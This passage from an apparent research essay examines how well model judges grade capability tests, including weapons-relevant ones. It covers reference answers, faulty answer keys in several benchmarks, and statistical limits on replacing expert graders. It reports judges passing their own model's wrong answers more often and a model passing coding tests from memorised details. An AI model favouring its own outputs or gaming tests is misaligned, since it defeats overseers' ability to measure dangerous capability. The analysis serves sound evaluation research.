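| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
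| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges graded far worse on questions they had answered incorrectly than on those they had answered correctly, while the fifth, Yi, did poorly on both. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped little on the questions it had failed, as expected, since that answer was wrong. A human reference brought agreement back up on those questions, so they were probably not impossible to grade.

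The reference also mattered more than the size of the judge. Across all questions, the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, reached 0.52 with references it had written itself and 0.47 without a reference.

A model can write the reference answer, provided the answer is correct. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave all five judges its answers, which people had verified, as references. Kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with none. References that people had deliberately made wrong lowered kappa to 0.21, well below the 0.50 with references from unrelated questions. Someone would therefore still have to know enough to check a key drafted by a model, and expert keys contain errors too.

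### Where the finance test is weaker than it looks

The human graders had the reference and were told to grade only against it, treating it as correct even if they spotted an error. A judge given the same reference was bound to agree with them more, so part of the recovery in the last column comes from the study's design. The graders never worked without the reference, so the study doesn't show whether they would have graded better than GPT-4o if neither had it.

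This objection doesn't apply to the gap within the no-reference column, which matters more to the argument. But the researchers sorted questions by a single response from each model, so a question that a model gets right half the time could land in either group. Such mixing usually makes two groups look more alike than they are, so the real gap may be larger than the table shows.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all responses deserve the same verdict, because much of the agreement then happens by chance. This probably explains why GPT-4o with a human reference appears to grade better on questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had answered correctly (0.59). The main result also holds under F1, which the researchers report as well. F1 combines the share of correct responses that a judge passes with the share of passed responses that are correct. With a human reference, GPT-4o's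 F1 was 0.84 on the questions it had failed and 0.86 on the others. Without one, it was 0.34 and 0.83.

In its strictest form, though, the argument is overstated. Krumdick and colleagues also showed judges two responses at a time, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. On questions they had answered incorrectly, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.30 and Llama 0.39 without a reference answer. Both could sometimes recognise the better answer without having produced it, as the optimists expect. Phi 4 did no better than chance. But choosing between two answers is easier than grading one, and evaluators who want to know whether a single protocol would work don't have a guaranteed correct one to compare it with.

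Knowing the answer isn't enough either. On questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4o scored only 0.46 alone. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common assumption that a model that is good at a task will be good at evaluating it. The paper cites experiments in which judges followed their own reading of the grading criteria instead of the instructions, and mixed up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. A judge might know that lysozyme survives mild heating and still give a bad protocol a good mark because it is well written.

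### When the key contradicts the judge

A judge model still relies partly on its own knowledge when it has a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct reference with a wrong name or other entity and pairing it with answers that matched either the original or the replacement. The judges should have graded by the reference they were given. Across a broad set of models, grading became much less reliable because the judges disregarded references that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Common changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

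Since the replacement references were false, a judge that ignored one was often factually right. Krumdick and colleagues also saw a few cases where a judge detected and overruled a deliberately wrong reference. A judge would have to do the same with the lysozyme rubric that penalises heating. The worrying case is when the key is right and the judge's information is out of date. An expert who writes a key from unpublished bench work may well contradict the literature the judge was trained on. Krumdick's last column suggests that judges usually defer to a correct key, but its questions came from finance, mathematics and reasoning, where experts can show each step.

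### An average can hide the questions the judge can't answer

Evaluators often describe a judge by one number, its overall agreement with known answers. Suppose a judge gives the correct verdict on 95% of responses to questions it can answer and on 60% of the rest. If it can answer a share s of the questions, its overall accuracy is

0.95s + 0.60(1 − s).

On a test where the judge can answer 80% of the questions, 88% of its verdicts are correct (0.76 + 0.12). On a harder test where the same judge can answer only half the questions, 77.5% are correct (0.475 + 0.30). An evaluator who validated the judge on the first test and used it on the second would expect about one wrong verdict in eight and get more than one in five.

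The errors are also concentrated in the questions the judge can't answer. On the easier test, these make up a fifth of the questions but produce two thirds of the mistakes, or 8 of the 12 in every 100 verdicts. On the harder test, they produce 20 of the 22.5 mistakes per 100 verdicts. If they happen to be the questions closest to a weapons threshold, a respectable average accuracy offers little reassurance.

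*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased when a judge performs unevenly across a test, and proposes allowing for different error rates in different parts of the test. To do that here, evaluators would have to know which questions the judge can't answer. If the questions have a trusted answer key, evaluators can find out by having the judge answer them first, as Krumdick and colleagues did, but without a key they have to guess.

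### Newer judges without a key

*No Free Labels* used judge models that are now old. The 2026 revision kept the same models because each new candidate would have needed another round of expert grading. Current models have far more knowledge and can reason at length before giving a verdict, so the effect may not hold for them.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, offers some evidence that the limit moves to what the judge knows. Two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered and graded open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On 12 of the questions, Lin had these six judges grade the same answers with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, then with neither. Lin measured the judges' agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that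 comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

| What the judge received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Full rubric with official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by 0.074 of full marks and, on the typical question, reduced the spread between answers to 68% of what it had been with the full rubric. The official answers, which Lin had slipped in among the others, now earned only 0.957 of full marks. So the judges became more generous to the models' answers but marked down some answers known to be right.

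The results on reasoning effort also fit this view. When a judge had the rubric, raising its reasoning effort changed its average grade by at most 0.006, and the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 graded no more reliably than the cheaper models. Effort began to matter once the official answer was removed, as one would expect if that answer had been supplying knowledge the judge then had to find on its own.

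Twelve questions is a small sample, and Lin used no human graders, so except where he had official answers to compare with, he could measure whether the judges agreed but not whether they were right. Agreement can be misleading, because judges can also agree by giving every answer the same mark. They nearly did so on six other questions, for which the examiners had published no guidance beyond, at most, a reference answer, and their agreement was about as close as usual. Most of those questions asked for free-form writing, so Lin doesn't attribute the result to the missing guidance alone. He also didn't run the frontier models without the official answer, which is the test an evaluator would most like to see.

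### Too generous, or too quick to accuse

Other work also suggests that judges are too generous. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) as finding that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines judges whose verdicts are used as rewards to train another model. At the default threshold, these judges accepted 62–87% of answers and rewarded 18–55% of the wrong ones.

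Generosity does more than inflate a score. Let a candidate answer a share ρ of the questions correctly, and let the judge pass a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The measured score is

tρ + f(1 − ρ),

and the measured gap between two candidates is (t − f) times the real gap. Suppose t is 0.95 and f is 0.40. A candidate that is right half the time scores 67.5%, and one that is right 30% of the time scores 56.5%. The weaker model looks nearly twice as capable as it is, and a real difference of 20 points has shrunk to 11. In a weapons test, then, a generous judge overstates the danger of each model and understates how much more dangerous the new one is than the last.

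A judge that is too strict must reject some right answers, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* gives a formula for the minimum share. If a share ρ of all answers is right and the judge accepts a smaller share A, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right answers, however much it knows. For example, if half the answers are right and the judge accepts 35% of all answers, it rejects at least 30% of the right ones.

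Judges can also be too harsh. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to look for defects. One judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences from news summaries when it read them without the original article, and 31% when it had the article. The instruction to look for defects probably accounts for some of this harshness, much as a critic in assisted grading tends to push marks down.

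Their results on questions with a single correct answer are more telling. A judge that saw only the candidate's answer flagged 20% of correct answers, and this rose to 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the question led the judge to work out its own answer and grade against that. That would be the process the argument describes, here producing false fails. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The direction of the error seems to depend on how the judge is set up, so evaluators have no fixed correction that would suit every case.

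### Supplying the missing facts

If a judge fails because it lacks knowledge, the obvious remedy is to supply that knowledge. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, compared judges that saw only a claim with the same judges when they also had the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The three judges ranged from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much, but the extra capability barely improved accuracy.

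Those claims were about what a particular document said, so even a perfect expert would have struggled without it. The experiment resembles Khan's debates over unseen stories more than it resembles grading virology. The single-answer questions come closer, since a judge might know the answers already. There, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with a passage of relevant knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. (A correct answer often repeats the reference, which makes part of the last gain easy.)

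Kumar and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer such questions itself. It got 44.6% right from memory and 94.8% right with the relevant passages. So the same material that helps a model grade answers also helps it answer the questions. With supplied evidence, the judge can answer more questions and its grading improves accordingly, so the two abilities remain linked.

A judge with a search tool has to find the right document first, and finding the wrong one can make its grading much worse. When the researchers gave a judge the source for a different item, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. Hiding the right source among as many as ten irrelevant documents did less harm, lowering the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A search that returns too much is therefore much safer than one that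 misses the relevant paper. This may partly explain the uneven gains that You and colleagues found among judges that gather their own evidence.

Giving the judge the source can also help little when the document is long. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. A reference answer can make the judge less accurate when many answers are acceptable. On the news summaries, the judge scored 0.769 with the article, but 0.618 when it also had a correct summary by a human, because it began to flag sentences that the human had left out. A weapons-relevant protocol is more like a summary than a single-answer question in this respect, because more than one method can work, as with lysozyme.

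Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before most of these runs, and 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard. Their measurements deserve more weight than the accompanying theory of regulation.

### A better judge usually meets a better candidate

Defenders of model judges can accept nearly all of this and still say that the limit rises. GPT-4o failed 61 of Krumdick's 200 questions. A stronger judge would fail fewer, and so would give poor verdicts on fewer. A model judge also has to beat only the expert it replaces, and GPT-5.5 has already outscored the specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If the limit depends on what the judge can answer, it should be higher with GPT-5.5 than with the typical virologist on questions of that kind, even though GPT-5.5 got only about half of them right and would be unreliable on the rest.

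AI-assisted grading helps most when the judge knows much more than the candidate. A model from 2026 could probably regrade GPT-4o's finance answers very well. But evaluators test models before release, when the candidate is at least as new as any judge they can get. The judge's usefulness then depends on whether it lacks the same knowledge as the candidate.

Suppose judge and candidate can each answer 80% of the questions, and the judge again gives correct verdicts 95% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% on the rest. If the questions the two can't answer are unrelated, the judge can answer 80% of those the candidate gets wrong, and it accepts 12% of the wrong answers. If they are the same questions, the judge can answer none of those the candidate gets wrong, and it accepts 40% of the wrong answers. The judge's overall accuracy is 88% in both cases. Models trained on much the same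 literature probably fall between these extremes, and closer to the second when one company built both.

In a sign of this, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly passed more of their own responses than of other models', and the difference was largest when the judges had no reference or one they had written themselves. Lin found no preference for models from a judge's own family when judges had the rubric, so the rubric, like a reference written by someone else, seems to protect against this bias. A judge from another developer might also help, if its gaps in knowledge really are different from those of the model it grades.

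The other way to give a judge an advantage over the candidate is to provide something the candidate didn't have. In one of Kumar's tests, a mid-tier judge with the source found errors more accurately than the most capable judge without it. Evaluators could also let a judge spend longer on each answer or read papers that the candidate never saw. This works as long as someone has written the relevant fact down. If no document describes a step, the judge has to rely on its own beliefs. If the candidate has worked out something new, the judge may well mark it wrong.

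## The view that the limit stays in the experts' answer keys and rubrics

In the finance test, a reference answer written by a person let even a small model grade questions it couldn't answer itself. A judge used this way mostly compares the candidate's answer with the reference answer, so its grade measures how close the candidate came to what one expert, or a few, knew when they wrote the reference. If the candidate's answer goes beyond what those experts knew, the comparison can't show it. A better judge has the same limit if it also follows the reference answer.

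An answer key can mislead a judge who follows it faithfully if the key is wrong, or if it is correct but omits another method that works. A rubric can also give marks for mentioning a step even if the candidate didn't get it to work.

### The key is wrong

When the key is wrong, candidates that answer correctly fail, and candidates that make the key writer's mistake pass. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong and a candidate answers a share c of all questions correctly. On the questions with wrong keys, its answer matches the key a share m of the time. Its measured score is

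(1 − e)c + em.

If a fifth of the answer keys are wrong, and matches with wrong keys are too rare to matter, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 24%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 72%, and a flawless one scores 80%. The loss grows from 6 points to 20 as the model improves, so wrong keys lower the scores of the most capable models the most. At that error rate, a flawless model would only just reach 0.80, the threshold Anthropic used for its two long virology tasks.

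Matches with a wrong answer in the key matter more when that answer is a common misconception, because weaker models and human specialists who share it gain marks. Evaluators often compare models with specialists who answered the same questions, so the error makes the specialists look better than they are and narrows a stronger model's measured lead over them.

### The key leaves out a method that works

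A protocol that crystallises lysozyme out of salted egg white loses three points under the rubric for the column method. Nothing in the rubric is false, but its writer had only one method in mind. The candidates most likely to lose marks this way are those that know obscure literature or have worked out something new. These false fails bias the danger estimate downwards for the kind of ability an evaluator most wants to know about, such as finding an easier route than the experts had thought of.

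Mathematicians met such answers in First Proof, a test in which specialists refereed AI systems' proofs. Lauren Williams, who worked on it, told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a few solutions were correct and novel, with proofs significantly different from those of the human authors. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes another case, in which an AI system used a strategy that the problem's authors had identified but found too tedious. Both kinds of answer would have failed under a rubric that listed the steps of the authors' own proofs. The referees could give credit because a proof contains what a specialist needs to check it, though they needed two days of intensive work together to get through the answers.

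A key that records only the final answer avoids the problem. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, a program checks only the final answer. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. It got full credit because its answer was right, though whether it deserved full credit is debatable, since the problem had turned out easier than its author intended. For a weapons-relevant protocol, the equivalent of a final answer would be the finished product, which nobody is going to make just to grade a response.

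### The rubric pays for a mention

A candidate can also score 7 out of 7 on the lysozyme rubric by naming the cation exchanger, the pH 9 buffer, the release with salt and the activity test. Its protocol will still fail if the starting buffer is too salty for the enzyme to stick to the column. The rubric writer could add an item about the salt in the starting buffer, but would have to think of it first, as with any other missing detail.

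Adding up points makes this worse, because one failed step can ruin a whole protocol. Suppose a candidate names all ten steps in a rubric and describes each one well enough to work 90% of the time, independently of the others. The candidate gets full marks, but the whole protocol has only about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of working, so false passes like this exaggerate the danger.

This exaggeration doesn't cancel out the capability that keys hide, because the two errors affect different answers. The crystallisation protocol, which works, scores 4 out of 7, while the salty one, which fails, scores 7. A faithful judge ranks them in the wrong order, and averaging over more judges won't change that.

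### Chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Public audits give some idea of how often expert-written keys are wrong. Of the three best-documented audits, one covers chemistry and biology, but none concerns a weapons test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions meant to be at the edge of human knowledge. Reviewers checked the submissions, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a question's rationale if it would take more than five minutes.

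In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse examined the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that have no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the team used both independent specialists and Crow, an AI agent that searches and reads scientific papers. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

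Phan and colleagues replied in a revision of their paper, reporting disagreement rates between 15.4% and 25% in their own checks. The rate was about 18% in the check they ran in response to FutureHouse. A disagreement rate isn't quite an error rate, because the dissenting expert may be wrong. The published papers that Crow found can be wrong too. Still, even a 15.4% rate would matter on a test where a few points decide whether a model crosses a threshold.

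### FrontierMath, before and after

FrontierMath began with more careful checking. More than 60 mathematicians took part, and expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024). Second reviews of a random sample found errors needing correction in about 1 problem in 20.

A year and a half later, in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. The 12 June changelog entry in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

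The errors mostly lowered scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, while their rankings stayed similar. The faulty keys had therefore hidden some of every model's ability but barely affected comparisons between models. This matters little for deciding which model is better at mathematics. But weapons evaluators usually compare a model with a fixed threshold, so an error that lowers every model's score does real harm.

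### Tests for repaired code

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real faults reported in open-source Python projects. The model receives the fault report and the code, and its repair must pass hidden tests taken from the original human repair. These tests are an answer key in the form of a program. They had already been through one round of cleaning in 2024, when OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

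OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

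The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required particular details of the human repair. In one case the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one problem cover three faults in a mathematical routine when the description covers only one.

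The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, and the audit doesn't show how many of the 362 problems outside it have flaws. Still, 16% was enough to matter, because the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and OpenAI was asking whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

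The audit also found that the tests, besides rejecting good solutions, passed some that relied on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. To see how common such memories were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem, and all three could reproduce details of some original problems or repairs.

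OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

### Why wrong keys collect among the hard questions

Ríos traces the errors in Humanity's Last Exam to the way its organisers selected questions, which was to keep those that leading models got wrong. A model can get a question wrong because it is hard or because the key is. Let e again be the share of wrong keys among all submitted questions, and let a be the share of soundly keyed questions that the models answer correctly. If models never match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the questions they "fail" is

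e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

If 5% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys and models can answer half of the sound questions, wrong keys account for about 10% of the questions models fail. That share rises to 34% if models can answer 90% of the sound questions, and to 84% if they can answer 99%. This happens even though the error rate in the keys stays the same, because models fail fewer of the sound questions.

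The same arithmetic applies to any fixed test as models improve, and it is a particular problem for biology. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many tasks no longer tell models apart, and that recent gains have come mainly on difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. If so, evaluators now learn the most from the kind of task where a wrong answer key is most likely to go unnoticed, because when every model fails a question, evaluators can't tell from the scores whether it is very hard or has a wrong key.

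### When a model's objection corrects the key

Supporters of AI-assisted grading can also cite these audits. The mathematicians who wrote and reviewed FrontierMath missed many errors. Other mathematicians who checked a 2024 sample found errors in 5% of problems, while a later review with AI assistance found them in 42%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2024 sample came from an early version of the benchmark and the later count may include smaller errors. But differences in what counts as an error are unlikely to explain such a large gap on their own.

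Experts had missed these errors but could confirm them once the AI system had pointed them out, so their limit did rise. The rise also lasted, because every later candidate is graded against the corrected key, whereas help with grading a single answer improves only that answer's grade.

A model's answer that was marked wrong can reveal a mistake by the experts. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that evaluators found faults in two of the hardest problems while testing GPT-5.2 and related models. Two versions of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both problems, and three other models for one. On a set of about 48, two problems are worth roughly four percentage points.

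Ordinary grading tends to leave such objections unrecorded. The model judge in Humanity's Last Exam is instructed not to argue for any answer other than the official one. That keeps scores consistent, but someone has to gather the objections separately, for example by listing the questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. As with SecureBio's disputed virology keys, the models' agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, but it is an easy way to decide which keys an expert should check.

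The three audits used models in different ways. FutureHouse had Crow read the literature, and Epoch AI's reviewers followed up on issues flagged by an AI-assisted review. In OpenAI's audit, engineers used o3's failures only to decide where to look, and found the faulty tests themselves.

### Objections that nobody can confirm, and errors that nobody raises

A corrected answer key is only as reliable as the check used to correct it. Mathematicians can work through a proof or run a calculation, and engineers can run code. In chemistry and biology, FutureHouse relied on published papers, which were inconclusive for about a fifth of the questions. The proportion would probably be higher for weapons-relevant protocols, where much of the practical knowledge is unpublished and nobody is allowed to run the experiment. An expert would then have no way to tell whether a model's objection to a colleague's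 key was right.

Evaluators can always delete a disputed question, which takes less knowledge than correcting it because a serious doubt is enough. But deleting every disputed question would remove the ones where a model might know more than the experts, leaving only those on which experts and models already agree.

Checking where the model disagrees with the answer key can't reveal errors they share. If a fraction e of the keys is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer for a fraction m of those, the search can find at most e(1 − m) and misses em. For example, if 20% of keys are wrong and the model shares the error in 30% of those cases, the search can find errors in at most 14% of all keys and misses those in the other 6%, where the model's wrong answers are marked correct. A second model helps only if it doesn't share the error.

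Checking only the problems that models fail also biases the correction. OpenAI's engineers looked at problems that o3 couldn't reliably solve, which is the right place to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the 362 other problems, because models pass them. Such an audit can turn fails into passes but rarely the reverse, so corrected scores tend to rise. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a dangerous capability may accept that bias, but it is less acceptable if the result could keep a harmless model off the market.

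Epoch AI's review had a better chance of finding errors in questions on which everyone agrees, because it covered the whole benchmark. A reviewing model can flag a problem that every candidate "solved" if it detects the mistake itself. Random second reviews also reach these questions, but the early experience with FrontierMath suggests that unaided reviewers miss most of the errors.

### Rubrics written by models

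If experts' answer keys limit grading, evaluators might have a model write the keys instead. A model can list twenty acceptable ways to purify lysozyme in the time a chemist needs to list one, so it could fill many of the gaps that cause good answers to be marked wrong. It would count a CM column as a cation exchanger, and it might well include crystallisation.

Whether this escapes the experts' limit depends on who checks the list. If nobody does, the limit is set by the model that wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues, for example, had to rewrite many of GPT-4's reference answers. If the model that wrote the rubric comes from the same family as the candidate, the candidate can also earn marks for misconceptions they share. A separate judge can't correct this by applying the rubric carefully. If one model both writes the rubric and grades with it, the rubric may make its grades more consistent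 without adding any knowledge to them.

If experts check a model's draft of the rubric, the process has the same strengths and limits as a model's critique. Experts can confirm a single rubric item much more easily than a whole protocol, even if they would never have thought of the item themselves, so the finished rubric can be better than anything they would have written alone. Omissions are harder to catch because people reviewing a list mostly check what is on it, and a long, polished list gives little sign that anything is missing.

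This division of labour is cleaner in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so no grader has to judge it. That checking is extremely reliable, but the result still depends on whether someone understood the problem well enough to translate it correctly into Lean. For FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems, Epoch AI took 50 translations from an existing Google project and had AI write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and had passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that there may be errors. An error in translation could turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the computer would then certify a valid proof of the wrong statement.

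A model can also revise a rubric after seeing candidates' answers, which is a good way to discover unforeseen methods. But the standard then moves towards whatever recent models tend to produce, including confident mistakes that the reviewers couldn't rule out. Scores under the old and new rubrics also aren't comparable, so evaluators have to regrade earlier models' answers before they can say whether the latest model is more dangerous.

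Outsiders can rarely tell which of these arrangements produced a published score, because a detailed rubric for a weapons-relevant task is itself sensitive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe how they created their grading criteria and controlled their quality. If some details are too sensitive to publish, it recommends that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the model report. The statement could usefully include whether a model drafted the rubric and how many items the experts changed or added.

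## How many expert grades a judge can replace

An evaluator who trusts experts more than judges can still use a judge to save money. The judge grades every answer, experts carefully grade a random sample, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the judge's score. If this worked well enough, a hundred expert grades might support a test with ten thousand answers. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) found that the method can save at most half of the expert grading when the candidate is at least as good at the task as the judge is at grading it.

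This is a mathematical result, so it doesn't go out of date as experiments on old models do. But it assumes that the experts' grades are correct. That is reasonable for an exam but doubtful for answers that experts struggle to judge.

### The judge's two error rates

Dorner and colleagues treat every answer as simply right or wrong. Let b be the candidate's true pass rate, p the share of right answers that the judge passes, and q the share of wrong answers that it fails. Judge bias is the judge's score minus the true one:

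(1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b.

The first product is the share of all answers that are false passes, and the second is the share that are false fails. Agreement, here meaning how often the judge's verdict matches the true grade, is

bp + (1 − b)q.

Suppose b = 0.90, p = 0.90 and q = 0.80. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The judge passes 810 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so it reports a score of 83%, and its bias is −0.07. It gives the correct verdict on 890 answers, so agreement is 0.89.

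A judge can have a high agreement rate and still be heavily biased. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement, the level reported for model judges on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if they are more than 30 points apart. To guarantee the ranking of models two points apart, the judge would need an agreement rate above 99% on both.

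A judge can reach high agreement without reading the answers. If it passes a random 90% of this candidate's answers, its agreement is 82% and its bias is zero, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

A judge's bias distorts comparisons most when it differs between candidates. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by its own answers, 80 of which are right. Candidate A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. The judge fails A on those 5, because its own answers to them are wrong, and passes A on the other 95, including 15 that both get wrong. Candidate B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so the judge fails B on those 15 and passes it on the other 85. The judge scores A at 95 and B at 85, but the true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B.

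Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses in this way if there are two possible answers and every candidate correctly answers every question the judge does. The second condition is plausible, since earlier research found that the better of two classifiers mostly succeeds wherever the weaker one does. With more possible answers, a candidate can give a wrong answer that differs from the judge's, and the judge will mark it wrong. Llama 3 70B, whose own accuracy was 79%, judged the ten leading models on MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used. It ranked them badly out of order but didn't fully reverse the ranking.

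The pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. In another run on MMLU, the researchers used an artificial judge that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly because its errors were unrelated to any candidate's strengths.

### Correcting the score with a sample

Prediction-powered inference is a standard way to make the correction. Suppose the judge passes 83% of 10,000 answers. Experts then grade 100 answers drawn at random and pass 90 of them, while the judge passes 83 of the same 100. The judge's measured bias is −7 points, and subtracting it from the judge's score gives 90%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, however poor the judge is. But it corrects only the average, so the judge's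 verdict on any single answer stays as unreliable as before, which matters if the danger lies in one unusual protocol.

A method that is right on average can still miss the true pass rate on a single sample of 100 answers. With b = 0.90, experts who graded 100 answers and ignored the judge would typically miss it by 3 points. Plain subtraction misses it by about 3.3 points, so using the judge makes the estimate worse. The judge's bias is harder to measure than the pass rate itself because the judge and the experts disagree on 11% of answers, while the candidate is wrong on only 10%.

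The remedy is to average the corrected score with the experts' own score, giving more weight to whichever varies less. Here the corrected score gets a weight of about 0.44, and the typical error falls to 2.5 points, which experts alone would need about 145 grades to match. With the best weights, the combination is never less precise than the expert grades alone.

### Why more judge grades soon stop helping

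How much the judge adds depends on ρ, which in this section is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true grades. It is 1 if the verdicts match the true grades every time and 0 if knowing the verdict doesn't help to predict the grade. The gain, meaning the factor by which the judge multiplies the worth of the expert grades, is at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, ρ² is about 0.31, so the gain is at most about 1.45. With 1,000 judge grades, the 100 expert grades are as informative as about 140 would be alone. With 10,000 or even a million judge grades, that number is about 145. Extra judge grades make the estimate of the judge's average grade for the candidate more precise, but only expert grades show how far that average is from the truth.

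Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method is more precise than the weighted average, given the same random samples and no model of how the judge's errors depend on the question.

### The twofold limit

Their main theorem covers a judge that is no better than the candidate. If agreement is at least 0.5 and no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2. Even unlimited grades from such a judge can therefore at most double the value of each expert grade.

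The example helps show why. The candidate gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a useful judge would find those errors. This judge fails 170 answers, but only 80 of them are wrong. Because it makes more mistakes than the candidate (110 against 100), its false alarms outnumber the real errors it finds (90 against 80).

A twofold gain is also the extreme case. A more general proof in the paper's appendix puts the ceiling at 2b, where b is the candidate's pass rate, so the ceiling is 1.8 when the candidate passes 90% of the time. To reach 1.8, a judge would have to make exactly as many mistakes as the candidate and never pass a wrong answer. For the yes-or-no questions, where the candidate has all the information the judge has, the gain is at most 1.125, so 100 expert grades combined with the judge's are worth at most 112 expert grades alone.

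A more accurate judge can replace more expert grades. If the judge's error rate is at least ε times the candidate's, with ε no greater than 1, the judge can multiply the effective number of expert grades by at most 2/ε. A judge with half the candidate's error rate could therefore multiply it by up to four. A factor of ten would require an error rate no more than a fifth of the candidate's, which is plausible when a new model grades an old one but rarely in a test before release.

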